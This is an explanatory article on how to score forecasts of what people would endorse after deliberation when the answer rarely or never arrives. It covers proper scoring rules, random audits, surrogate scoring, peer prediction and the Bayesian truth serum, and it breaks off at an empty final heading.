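# Scoring predictions of reflective endorsement that may never resolve

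## What is being forecast, and why does ordinary scoring fail?

Most forecasting concerns events, such as who wins an election, how many people a disease kills, or what oil costs in March. Forecasters can also try to predict what a person or a public would approve of after thinking a matter through with good information and enough time. Governments pay for citizens' assemblies partly to learn such judgments, and some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person just is what she would value after the right kind of reflection. A forecast would take far less time and money than the reflection. But sponsors normally reward forecasters by comparing their predictions with the answer once it is known, and the answers to these questions seldom arrive. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, including checking a random sample of the forecasts, scoring forecasters against one another,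 and running markets that settle on their own later prices.

Jens, an imaginary Danish voter, approves today of a law that would give every pig at least 1.3 square metres indoors and 2.4 outdoors, and he accepts that pork would cost more. A forecaster who has met him puts the probability that he would still approve after two weeks of informed discussion at 0.7. A real Danish citizens' assembly asked for the same amount of space in 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Fewer pigs, more space*.

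The forecaster is predicting Jens's *reflective endorsement*, which means what he would approve of after a specified process of informed, careful reflection. The *deliberation procedure* is that process, here two weeks with a reading list, speakers and discussion partners. *Resolution* is the event that fixes the answer used to score the forecast, such as Jens marking yes or no on the last afternoon. The *resolver* is the person, panel or system whose judgment counts as the answer, in this case Jens.

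The procedure has to be specific, because what people see affects which way their views change. In *Public Attitudes to Housing Systems for Pregnant Pigs*, one respondent who had mildly favoured keeping sows in stalls called the practice completely unfair on learning how small the stalls were. Two strong supporters of group housing came round to stalls, one of them after seeing the wounds that grouping causes. Showing Jens the stalls is therefore a different procedure from showing him the wounds, and the forecaster needs to know which he will see. She also needs to know when the procedure ends. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that at least 20% of participants changed their minds more than once during a Danish deliberative poll on the euro in 2000.

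A deliberative poll is the closest method in regular use to what Jens would go through. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced reading, seat them in small groups, let them question competing experts, and poll them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the aim as revealing what a representative microcosm of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. The Danish assembly on animal welfare had a similar aim. Its organisers wrote to 10,012 people, got 491 expressions of interest, and drew 36 participants by lot, of whom 31 came regularly. EPTA's *Citizen's panel on animal welfare* lists two full weekends and three online evenings, about 32 hours in total, and the organisers afterwards recommended allowing more time.

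The members approved their 33 measures by an average of 97%. That figure is a poor guide to what Jens would endorse, since the members wrote the measures themselves and came from the one in twenty invitees who had volunteered. Other deliberations have ended differently. In *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* (Walker, Egan and colleagues, 2019), 15 New Zealanders polarised over two and a half days, several of them moving to strong support or strong opposition. In *Knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors on animal agriculture* (Werch, 2025), 40 self-selected students moderated their positions during a modified deliberative poll run over a ten-week course. Even a reliable average would leave Jens's own view uncertain, since *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three large deliberative polls changed places relative to one another instead of shifting together.

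### Paying for an honest probability

Suppose for now that Jens does sit through his two weeks. Write $y=1$ if he still approves and $y=0$ if he doesn't, and let $x$ be the probability that the forecaster reports. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the two best-known formulas as penalties, so that lower is better. For a yes/no question they come to:

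$$S_{\text{Brier}}(x,y)=(x-y)^2 \qquad\qquad S_{\log}(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\log x & \text{if } y=1\\ -\log(1-x) & \text{if } y=0\end{cases}$$

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse expected score. Both of these rules are strictly proper. If she believes 0.7 and reports 0.7, her expected Brier penalty is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. If she exaggerates to 0.9, it is $0.7\times0.1^2+0.3\times0.9^2=0.25$.

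| Report, given a belief of 0.7 | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite |

The general pattern for the Brier score, with $p$ for her belief, is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(x-p)^2 .$$

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability $p$ but reports $x$ expects a penalty of $p(1-p) + (x-p)^2$. The first term comes from her own uncertainty, and she can't reduce it by changing her report. The second is the extra penalty for misreporting, which *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) uses to show that the score is strictly proper. The logarithmic score penalises false certainty without limit, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that critics have objected to this,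 although the score is widely used in language modelling.

Some proper scoring rules are not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses the zero–one loss as the standard example. This loss depends only on whether the forecast fell on the right side of one half, so 0.7 and 0.9 receive the same score. Forecasters therefore have no particular reason to be exact, even though they gain nothing by lying.

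A strict rule also rewards the forecaster for gathering information. Suppose that a long talk with Jens's sister would move her forecast to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. Her expected Brier penalty after the talk is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17, against 0.21 without it. The talk therefore reduces her expected penalty by 0.04, which is worth 0.04 times whatever the sponsor pays per point. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) repeats a caveat from the earlier literature that all these calculations assume a risk-neutral forecaster who cares only about the payment.

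A prediction market also pays for the same thing. Traders buy and sell a share that pays one dollar if Jens still approves and nothing if he doesn't. If the price is 50 cents, a trader who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to gain 20 cents on each share she buys. Her buying pushes the price up, and at 70 cents she no longer expects to gain by buying more. Some markets use an automatic counterparty that applies a scoring rule directly. Whoever moves the price from $a$ to $b$ receives $S(a,y)-S(b,y)$ once the answer is known, which is the old price's penalty minus the new one's. Under the Brier score, a move from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.16 if Jens approves and loses 0.24 if he doesn't. A trader who believes 0.7 expects a profit of 0.04 from this move, and if she trades only once, she can't expect more by moving the price anywhere else. A trader who moves the price away from the truth expects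 to lose money, and the next trader can earn money by moving it back.

### How the answer goes missing

All of this requires an outcome $y$. Suppose that the deliberation takes place with probability $r$, regardless of what the forecaster reports, and that she receives no penalty if it doesn't. Her expected Brier penalty is then $r\,[\,p(1-p)+(x-p)^2\,]$. For any $r>0$, this is lowest at $x=p$, which is why Lehmann says that proper scoring still works when verification is merely unlikely, and why random audits are worth considering. At $r=0$, the penalty is zero for every $x$, so an honest 0.7, an exaggerated 0.9 and a number picked at random all score the same.

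For most questions about reflective endorsement, $r$ is zero because nobody runs the deliberation. Running it would take two weeks of Jens's time, plus speakers and moderators, which is a lot of effort to check one forecast. A sponsor who could do this for every question would have little need for forecasters.

Sometimes the answer comes too late to reward the forecaster. Someone who predicts what Danes will endorse in 2080 after due reflection may die before the question resolves. Lehmann also describes events that destroy the value of the reward. For example, a forecaster who is paid only if the firm survives the quarter has an incentive to report zero risk of bankruptcy.

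A government might also run the deliberation for only one option. Suppose a ministry collects forecasts on the space rule and on a ban on exporting live pigs, then convenes citizens to deliberate on whichever looks more promising from the forecasts. Nobody will ever score the forecasts about the other option, and the forecasters will have influenced which of their forecasts are scored.

The forecast can also change what it predicts, which makes it a *performative prediction*. If Jens reads on the first morning that experts give him a 90% chance of staying in favour, he may take that as a reason to stay, or as a provocation. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) gives a factual parallel in which different forecasts about Ebola may provoke different responses and so lead to different numbers of deaths. A chatbot that both predicts Jens and talks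 to him can influence him more directly. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, about 44% of the participants who discussed US political proposals with a language model, for an average of ten minutes, said afterwards that it had changed their views.

The last difficulty is that even when everything goes to plan, people can disagree about whether the recorded response counts as the answer. For example, Jens marks yes on the fourteenth day, but a critic objects that nobody showed him the wounds.

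Factual questions have some of these problems too. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus, a platform with human-written questions, has historically annulled about 8% of them, and that even professionally curated questions often lead to disputes over resolution. The paper's own system uses language models to write and resolve questions. A human expert checked 100 of these, taking an average of 13 minutes each, and found three that needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had halted data collection and two because the permitted sources did not publish the figure. Resolution mostly works for factual questions, but with Jens a missing answer is normal.

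### Four properties to ask for

Any scheme that pays forecasters when there is no answer to score against must use a substitute for $y$, and that substitute can go wrong in several ways.

The first test of a scoring method is whether a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting 0.7. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honesty is a best response, but this guarantee can be strong or weak. Under a strictly proper rule that scores reports against a real answer, honesty is best whatever anyone else does. When the payment depends on other people's reports, honesty may be best only if the others are honest too.

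Effort is separate from sincerity, because a forecaster can sincerely report a belief she has done nothing to improve. Lehmann points out that if gathering information takes any effort or money and her pay doesn't depend on it, gathering it is irrational. The talk with Jens's sister was worth 0.04 under the Brier score but would be worth nothing under a flat fee.

Colluding forecasters or outsiders can also manipulate scores and prices. Sempere and Lawsen write that on platforms that reward comparative accuracy, a forecaster can improve her standing by opening puppet accounts and having them forecast badly. They also describe Delphi Analytica, which published a dubious poll on Michigan's 2018 Senate race. On the betting site PredictIt, shares in the incumbent fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and finished the day at 70. Whatever the motive, the election would eventually settle those shares,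 whereas a market in Jens's considered opinion might never resolve.

The remaining property is whether the score rewards what the sponsor wants. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of $p(1-p)$ should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between $p$ and $1-p$, even if she knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.16, she should therefore skip every question between 0.2 and 0.8, including the one about Jens, where she can expect 0.21 at best. Every report she files is honest, but the sponsor learns nothing about the contested cases. When the forecasts concern values, the mismatch can be even greater, since a score might reward guessing what other forecasters will say about Jens when the sponsor wanted to know what he would endorse.

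### Why this matters for language models

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI system should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would collectively want if they knew more and thought faster. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, objects that this requires solving the whole extrapolation problem and that nobody today can check the output against anything external. Asking a model about Jens is a smaller version of the same request.

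Early evidence gives little reason to trust such answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used six language models to re-enact a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among real panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% after the three-day session. Among the simulated citizens, which the team built from real respondents' records, initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and with all six models a majority favoured halting by the end. Yet each model correctly named the real outcome when the researchers asked directly.

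*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested five older models against a 2019 US deliberation. The human participants' hostility to the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale, while hostility rose by 0.50 among GPT-5.1's personas and fell by 1.36 among Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

Neither comparison is quite fair. The Korean personas included only five facts about each respondent, and the American ones read a briefing, whereas the humans had also met and talked. Both teams also had the models play respondents rather than state a probability that Jens will approve, and a model that does the first badly might still do the second well. But the researchers could spot the errors only because real panels had met. A developer who wanted to train a model to forecast considered judgments could apply the logarithmic score only to the few questions that such panels have answered,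 because she has no $y$ to put in the formula for the others.

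## Is it enough to check a small random sample?

A ministry that can't pay for two weeks of deliberation on every question may still be able to pay for it on one question in fifty. In a *random audit*, the ministry collects all the forecasts, draws 2% of the questions at random, runs the deliberation on those without showing anyone the forecasts, and scores the forecasters on those questions alone. When a forecaster writes down 0.7 for Jens, she doesn't know whether the question about him will be drawn.

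Her best report is still the probability she believes. As long as the chance of an audit, $r$, doesn't depend on what she reports, it multiplies the expected penalty of every report by the same amount. This is true for any strictly proper penalty $S(x,y)$ the ministry uses, and a flat fee for taking part doesn't change it. Lehmann gives the example of a sponsor who asks whether ten studies would replicate. The sponsor can expect honest answers as long as there is some chance that somebody will rerun at least one of the studies. As with any score against a real answer, a forecaster's best report doesn't depend on what the others report.

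### What the draw has to be like

If the audit rate $r$ depends on the report, a forecaster can sometimes lower her expected penalty by exaggerating. Suppose a ministry focuses its audits where forecasters seem unsure, checking 10% of the forecasts between 0.2 and 0.8 and only 2% of the more extreme ones. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it expects a Brier penalty of $0.10\times0.21=0.021$. If she reports 0.81 instead, she expects $0.02\times0.222=0.0044$, which is almost four fifths lower.

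The ministry can prevent this by dividing each penalty by the chance of an audit given that report, or by fixing the audit rates before it sees any forecasts. For example, it could audit 10% of the questions about a pending bill and 2% of the others. Honest reporting would still be the best strategy for both groups of questions, although forecasters would work harder on those about the bill.

Whether a person is checked must also be unrelated to their answer, and this can fail when people refuse to take part. Suppose that 90% of the people who would end up supporting the pig law would complete the two weeks, but only 60% of those who would end up opposing it. A forecaster who believes 0.7 then does best by reporting $0.63/(0.63+0.18)$, or about 0.78, because the ministry will mostly score her on people who stayed. Few of the people invited to the Danish assembly volunteered, so this could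 easily happen.

Keeping the sample secret and trusting the ministry to audit it matter more for forecasters' effort than for their honesty. If forecasters find out early which questions the ministry has drawn, they will study those and guess the rest. Once the forecasts are in, the ministry also has a reason to skip the audits, because it already has what it wanted and each audit costs money. A forecaster who thinks the ministry is only 50% likely to keep its promise should treat a 2% audit rate as 1%. The ministry could reassure her by leaving the money with a third party and using public lottery numbers to pick the questions.

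### What it takes to make thinking worthwhile

Suppose that the forecaster starts at 0.5, which gives her an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. Thinking about Jens would cost her 2 dollars' worth of time and would move her to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. Either way her expected penalty falls to 0.16. If each point of penalty costs her $M$ dollars when there is an audit, thinking pays only if

$$r\times M\times(0.25-0.16)\;\ge\;2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\;\ge\;\frac{2}{0.02\times0.09}\approx 1{,}111 .$$

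With every question audited, 22 dollars per point would have been enough.

| Share of questions audited | Dollars per Brier point | Questions needed to get about 29 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 29 |
| 10% | 222 | 290 |
| 2% | 1,111 | 1,450 |
| 0.1% | 22,222 | 29,000 |

The last column is there because the ministry may also want to know which forecasters are good. Someone who always says 0.5 gets a penalty of exactly 0.25 every time. The forecaster who thinks averages 0.16, but each of her penalties is either 0.04 or 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.24. It takes about 29 audits before the difference of 0.09 is twice the standard error. Forecasters have an incentive to think from the first question, but the ministry needs many audits to tell who has been thinking. With 100 questions and an independent 2% chance of auditing each, there is a 13% chance that none is audited. The ministry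 can avoid this by promising to draw exactly two at random.

The payments can be affordable on average. If the ministry pays 1,111 dollars times the amount by which the forecaster's penalty falls below 0.25, someone who says 0.5 gets nothing. The forecaster who thinks makes an average of 100 dollars per audited question, or 2 dollars per question asked, which just covers her time. But she wins 233 dollars when she is right and loses 433 when she is wrong, so she must be able to pay her losses. If the ministry can't collect them, it could pay 1,111 dollars times one minus the penalty. She would then average 933 dollars per audited question, or nearly 19 per question asked. This may still be small compared with the cost of the deliberations. If two weeks with Jens cost 10,000 dollars, auditing 2% of the questions costs 200 dollars per question asked.

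All of this assumes that she is risk-neutral. If she is cautious, the large payments that low audit rates require can tempt her to misreport. The low rate itself doesn't, because the factor $r$ drops out when she compares reports. Suppose she values money by its square root, has no other money, and receives 1,111 dollars times one minus the penalty. When she believes 0.7, her best report is about 0.65, because it makes the bad outcome less bad in exchange for some expected money. A person with ordinary savings would have little reason to adjust her report this way for a 22-dollar bet.

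Lehmann mentions a growing literature on relaxing the assumption of risk neutrality. One device is to let the score set the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. Since she can only win or not win, she will want the highest chance of winning as long as she prefers more money to less, and she gets it by being honest. But she may still not do the work. If the prize is 1,111 dollars, thinking raises her overall chance of winning by 0.18 percentage points, and a cautious person may well prefer to keep her 2 dollars.

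### When the audit makes mistakes

A long weekend with Jens would cost much less than two weeks, so the ministry may decide to audit that way. We write $z$ for his answer on Sunday evening and $y$ for the answer he would give after the full two weeks. Suppose that 20% of the people who would approve after two weeks say no on Sunday, and 10% of those who would refuse say yes. If the ministry uses $z$ in place of $y$ in the Brier score, a forecaster who believes there is a 0.7 chance that $y$ is yes should report the chance of a yes on Sunday, which is $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.1=0.59$.

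Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give a formula that removes this distortion. Let $e^+$ be the chance of a wrong no (here 0.2) and $e^-$ the chance of a wrong yes (here 0.1). The ministry replaces $S$ with

$$R(x,z{=}1)=\frac{(1-e^-)\,S(x,1)-e^+\,S(x,0)}{1-e^+-e^-}\qquad R(x,z{=}0)=\frac{(1-e^+)\,S(x,0)-e^-\,S(x,1)}{1-e^+-e^-}$$

For a report of 0.7, the Brier penalties against the real answer would be $S(0.7,1)=0.09$ and $S(0.7,0)=0.49$. Putting these in gives

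$$R(0.7,1)=\frac{0.9\times0.09-0.2\times0.49}{0.7}=-0.024\qquad R(0.7,0)=\frac{0.8\times0.49-0.1\times0.09}{0.7}=0.547 .$$

If Jens would truly approve, he says yes on Sunday with probability 0.8, so the forecaster's expected penalty is $0.8\times(-0.024)+0.2\times0.547=0.09$. If he would truly refuse, he says yes with probability 0.1, so her expected penalty is $0.1\times(-0.024)+0.9\times0.547=0.49$. Both match the penalty she would have received if scored against his real answer, so 0.7 is again her best report.

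The correction makes her score more variable. The gap between her good and bad outcomes grows from 0.40 to 0.57, because the formula divides it by $1-e^+-e^-$. With both error rates at 0.4, the gap would be five times its original size. If the rates add up to one, a yes on Sunday is equally likely whatever Jens would say after two weeks, so the correction is impossible. The proof also assumes that, given the true answer, the errors are unrelated to what the forecaster knows. If she knows that Jens tends to agree with whoever spoke last, and has seen the programme, she can raise her expected score by predicting his error.

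The ministry needs to get the error rates from somewhere. It can run both the weekend and the full two weeks on a few people and compare. Liu and colleagues, developing a method from Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, also show how to estimate them with no audits at all. They turn a randomly chosen colleague's forecast into a yes or no by a weighted coin toss, so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes a yes 70% of the time, and use the result as $z$. Over many questions they count how often one such toss comes up yes, how often two colleagues' tosses on the same question both do, and how often three do. With $\pi$ for the share of questions whose true answer is yes, these frequencies should be

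$$\alpha_k=\pi\,(1-e^+)^k+(1-\pi)\,(e^-)^k,\qquad k=1,2,3,$$

which is three equations for three unknowns. The questions have to be similar and independent, each forecaster has to use the same strategy on all of them, and their signals have to be independent given the truth. On 14 sets of real human forecasts, Liu and colleagues found that the resulting scores assessed people's true accuracy better than other peer methods did.

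But the equations have two solutions. If 60% of the true answers are yes and the error rates are 0.2 and 0.1, the three frequencies are 0.52, 0.388 and 0.308. They are the same if 40% of the true answers are yes and the error rates are 0.9 and 0.8, which would make most reports wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore require the sponsor to know whether more than half of the true answers are yes. They say this is usually easy, and it may be for a scientific journal's replication rate. The ministry would find it harder to know whether people would endorse more than half of a list of proposed laws after proper reflection, since that is close to what it is asking.

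Real audits have a similar problem when they are all biased in the same direction. Suppose 65 of 100 audited people approve of the pig law. Perhaps 65% of Danes would approve on reflection. Or perhaps only half would, and persuasive speakers won over 30% of the others, which also gives 65. The audit results are the same in both cases, and so are the scores of forecasters who learn to expect 65%, so neither can be used to tell which case is true. The surrogate formula could correct for the speakers' influence if someone supplied the error rate of 0.3, but measuring that rate would require an undistorted deliberation for comparison.

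Repeating the audits with different speakers would show whether the choice of speakers affects the results, but not which set of speakers was fair. Factual estimates can often be checked against a better measurement, such as a full count after a poll, but Jens's considered opinion can only be checked against another deliberation procedure. Somebody then has to argue that the other procedure is better.

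### Learning slow judgments from quick ones

The few audited answers can also serve as training data for a model that predicts the rest. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt at this. Ought, the research organisation that ran the study with Oxford researchers, explains on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, that a single careful judgment might take five hours, which makes it impractical to collect many. The team hoped to train on many quick judgments and a few slow ones.

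The team gave volunteers two tasks. In the estimation task, people judged whether a quantity was above or below a figure, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and could not look anything up. In the other, they judged whether statements from the fact-checking site Politifact were true, and could search the web. In both tasks, people gave a probability and could then revise it twice. The three stages lasted 15, 60 and 180 seconds for estimation, and 30, 90 and 360 seconds for Politifact. The team collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people.

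The models had to predict a given person's final probability on a given question. To simulate a sponsor with few slow judgments, the team left most of these judgments out of the training data. In the most extreme version, the training data included slow judgments for only about 3% of the person–question pairs.

| Mean squared error against people's slow judgments | Politifact, all kept | Politifact, about 3% kept | Estimation, all kept | Estimation, about 3% kept |
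|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Neural network with question and user features | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Model told the true answer, predicting people's average response to it | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Hiding 97% of the slow judgments hurt the regression surprisingly little. This is mildly encouraging for a sponsor who audits 2%, but the regression had little accuracy to lose. With 3% of the judgments kept, it beat a constant guess of 50% by only 7% on Politifact and 17% on the estimation task. It also ignored the question's wording and the person's identity, so it could not have made useful predictions about a question that nobody had answered yet. A cruder model, which was given the true answer and predicted that everyone would be certain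 of it, did far worse than the constant guess, with errors of 0.242 and 0.216. Even on factual questions, then, predicting what people conclude after some thought is different from predicting the truth.

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their data was disappointing. People's slow answers were more accurate than their quick ones, but by less than the team had hoped, and differences between users were mostly hard to distinguish from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models of the day overfitted. In a pilot on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the team struggled to find a payment scheme that would keep workers from answering 50% to everything or cheating by looking up the answers. They also tried a task closer to Jens's case, asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Ought later discontinued the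 web app that collected the data.

Language models can now read the question, which removes one of the obstacles that existed in 2018. The models that re-enacted the Korean nuclear deliberation gave its real outcome, but they may have learned it in training, because it had been public since 2017. Audits held after the models have answered would be a fairer test, since no model could have seen the result beforehand.

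### Schemes of this kind

In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, Christiano (2016) proposed that a trusted moderator judge a small number of an online forum's comments. A machine-learning model would use those decisions and the users' votes to predict what the moderator would do with the rest, and the forum would act on the predictions. One weakness is that users supply much of the evidence. An attacker could open several accounts, have them vote in a fixed pattern on comments that the moderator is sure to hide, and later use the same pattern to get a comment he merely dislikes hidden.

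*Venire* (2024) describes a system for Reddit moderators that also predicts how each member of a moderation team would decide. It recommends sending a case to a panel when it predicts disagreement. This is a sensible use of the moderators' time, but it is not a random audit, because the panels' decisions only show how accurate the predictions are on cases where the system predicts disagreement. If people were paid to make these predictions, they could lower their chance of being checked by predicting agreement.

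Ozzie Gooen, who researches forecasting, has proposed a general version called prediction-augmented evaluation. In his example, Samantha is an excellent but slow reviewer of scientific papers. Other people spend a month predicting her ratings of 100 papers, and she then rates ten of them, chosen at random. A reviewer with 400 hours can spend 40 hours on each of ten papers instead of four on each of 100. The same argument applies to Jens, because the ministry can give each person a longer and better deliberation if it audits fewer people.

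Deep Funding, the largest of these schemes to hand out money, divides grants among the open-source projects that the Ethereum blockchain depends on. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reports how Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes the method, which its supporters call distilled human judgment: an open market of AI models proposes all the weights, and a randomly sampled human jury checks them. According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding*, the models that best match the jury's spot checks win the contest and set the payments to every project. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) puts the scale at about 30 main projects and 5,000 of their dependencies. Jurors compare only two at a time, which is meant to make the judgment easier.

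The models predicted the jurors' ratings to some extent. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports an error of 0.016 for the winning entry, against about 0.04 for a model with no useful features. But the ratings may not have been worth predicting. The organisers' *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that one juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other data, this gave Solidity roughly 25% of all the funding. The interface never showed jurors the consequences of their ratings, so nobody knows whether this one meant it, and a more accurate model would only have reproduced the rating more closely. The organisers also found it very hard to get busy experts to volunteer their judgment.

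Some entrants focused on the scoring. One wrote in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that he had given up "predicting human taste" and solved for the weights most consistent with the available judgments. Another, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, tuned his model on 162 known jury comparisons and reduced its error on the contest's measure by about 12%, but that figure measures the fit to comparisons he already had. The audit argument applies only to comparisons the organisers draw after the entries are in, because entrants have to forecast only those.

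### Where nobody can run the audit

Nobody can find out what Jens would endorse after thirty years of study, or if he knew every relevant fact and never made an error of reasoning. The audit rate $r$ for such questions is zero, and a bigger prize doesn't help, because the required payment $2/(0.09\,r)$ grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero. Mixing these questions with ones the ministry can audit doesn't help either, because each question has to state how long the reflection lasts, which lets forecasters tell the two kinds apart.

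A sponsor can still hope that forecasters who predict the two-week answers well will also predict the thirty-year ones well. It could test part of this by auditing some people after a day, others after two weeks and others after three months, and checking whether forecasters who did well on the shorter deliberations also do well on the longer ones. If they do, that would be some evidence, but opinions can change direction more than once, as some did in the Danish poll on the euro, and a trend over three months may not last thirty years.

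The same doubt applies to a language model trained on the audited answers. Ought wanted models that would stay well calibrated in situations unlike any they had seen, or at least recognise such situations and act conservatively. A model might learn to predict what people say after two weeks of balanced briefing, or what they would endorse on ideal reflection. If the two agree on every audited question, the model gets the same score whichever it has learned.

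## How can forecasts be scored when no answer is ever observed?

*Peer prediction* scores each person's report by how well it predicts other people's reports, so a sponsor who can't audit a question can still use it to score forecasts. The surrogate scoring rules that Liu and colleagues run without audits are a form of peer prediction.

These methods are easiest to understand when applied to questions of fact or taste. Suppose a city guide's editor wants to know whether diners enjoyed their meals at a new restaurant. Nobody can check what a diner really thought of her meal.

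### Paying people to agree

The simplest scheme rewards two people for giving the same answer. In the ESP Game, a 2004 online game, two strangers see the same picture and score points if they both type the same word. The game has collected labels for more than 100 million images. But Lehmann describes a player who recognises an Iberian lynx and is still better off typing "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

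Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that paying for agreement can reliably elicit common knowledge, meaning what all the players know, know that the others know, and so on. It can lose any other information the players have. In a wine version of one of their examples, two tasters each say whether a wine is French or Italian, and each earns a dollar if they match. The host pours bottle A (French) with probability 0.40, bottle B (Italian) with probability 0.35, or bottle C (Italian) with probability 0.25. The first taster can always tell French from Italian. The second recognises C but can't tell A from B, so his honest answer for both is "French", since A is slightly more likely.

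When the first taster gets an Italian wine, she knows it is Italian, but there is a 58% chance (0.35/0.60) that it is bottle B, in which case the second taster will say "French". She therefore says "French" too. Once the second taster works this out, he has no reason to say "Italian" even for bottle C. Both end up saying "French" every time, although the first taster always knows the answer and someone who had tasted nothing would have guessed Italian.

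### Turning an answer into a forecast

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a better method in 2005. The guide asks each diner only whether she liked her meal. From her answer, it calculates the probability she should assign to another diner having liked his, then scores that probability against the other diner's answer with a proper scoring rule.

Suppose everyone knows that half of new restaurants are good and half are mediocre, and that 90% of diners like their meal at a good one and 60% at a mediocre one. Before eating at a new restaurant, Ana expects 75% of diners to like their meals. If she likes hers, the chance that the restaurant is good rises to 0.6, and the chance that another diner there liked his is $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.6=0.78$. If she dislikes it, the chance that the restaurant is good falls to 0.2, and the chance that another diner there liked his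 is 0.66.

Suppose Ana disliked her dinner. If the guide paid for agreement, she should say she liked it, because two thirds of the others probably did. The 2005 method turns an honest "disliked" into a forecast of 0.66, which is what she believes, and a false "liked" into 0.78. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.224 if she is honest and $0.12^2=0.0144$ higher if she lies. This incentive is weak, since the guide would have to pay about 70 dollars per Brier point to make honesty worth one dollar to her.

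The guide also has to know what diners believed beforehand and how they update, which Lehmann thinks is unlikely in most real applications. Suppose Ana has read some rave reviews that the guide doesn't know about. Even after her bad dinner, she thinks 75% of the other diners liked theirs. That is closer to 0.78 than to 0.66, so she expects a higher score if she lies.

### The Bayesian truth serum

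*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a method that doesn't require the sponsor to know the prior. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The *Bayesian truth serum* rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted.

Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of people who gave answer $k$, and let $\bar y_k$ be the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. In a large group, someone who answered $k$ and predicted shares $y_1,y_2,\dots$ receives

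$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

where higher is better. Suppose that 30% of people answer yes and the geometric mean of their predictions for yes was 20%. Everyone who said yes gets an information score of $\ln(0.30/0.20)=\ln1.5$, or about 0.41. If each person predicted exactly 20%, everyone who said no gets $\ln(0.70/0.80)$, or about −0.13, despite being in the majority. The prediction score is at most zero, which is what someone who predicted 30% would get. A prediction of 20% costs about 0.03.

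Honest answers have a higher expected score because people treat their own reaction as evidence about other people's. Diners who liked their meal predict that 22% of diners disliked theirs, and diners who disliked it predict 34%. The collective prediction is between these two figures, so Ana, who disliked her meal, expects "disliked" to be more common than the group predicts. If many diners answer honestly, her expected information score is 0.17 if she says she disliked the meal and −0.12 if she says she liked it, even though she expects two thirds of them to disagree with her.

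The Bayesian Truth Serum can fail to reward honesty when few people answer. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three people in which an honest answer has an expected total score of −0.45 and a false one has 0.30. Their version works for yes/no questions with three or more people. It takes the second person's prediction of the share of people who will say yes, then raises it if the first person says yes and lowers it if she says no. The shift equals the distance from the prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The result counts as the first person's forecast of the third person's answer.

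For example, if the second person predicted 0.339 and the first says yes, the forecast becomes 0.678. The first person wants the forecast to be as close as possible to her real belief, and an honest answer moves it toward that belief. On a quadratic score where 1 is best, she expects 0.79 from an honest yes and 0.66 from a false no. A second score, for her own prediction of the third person's answer, gives her a reason to make that prediction honestly too.

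### Trading on other people's answers

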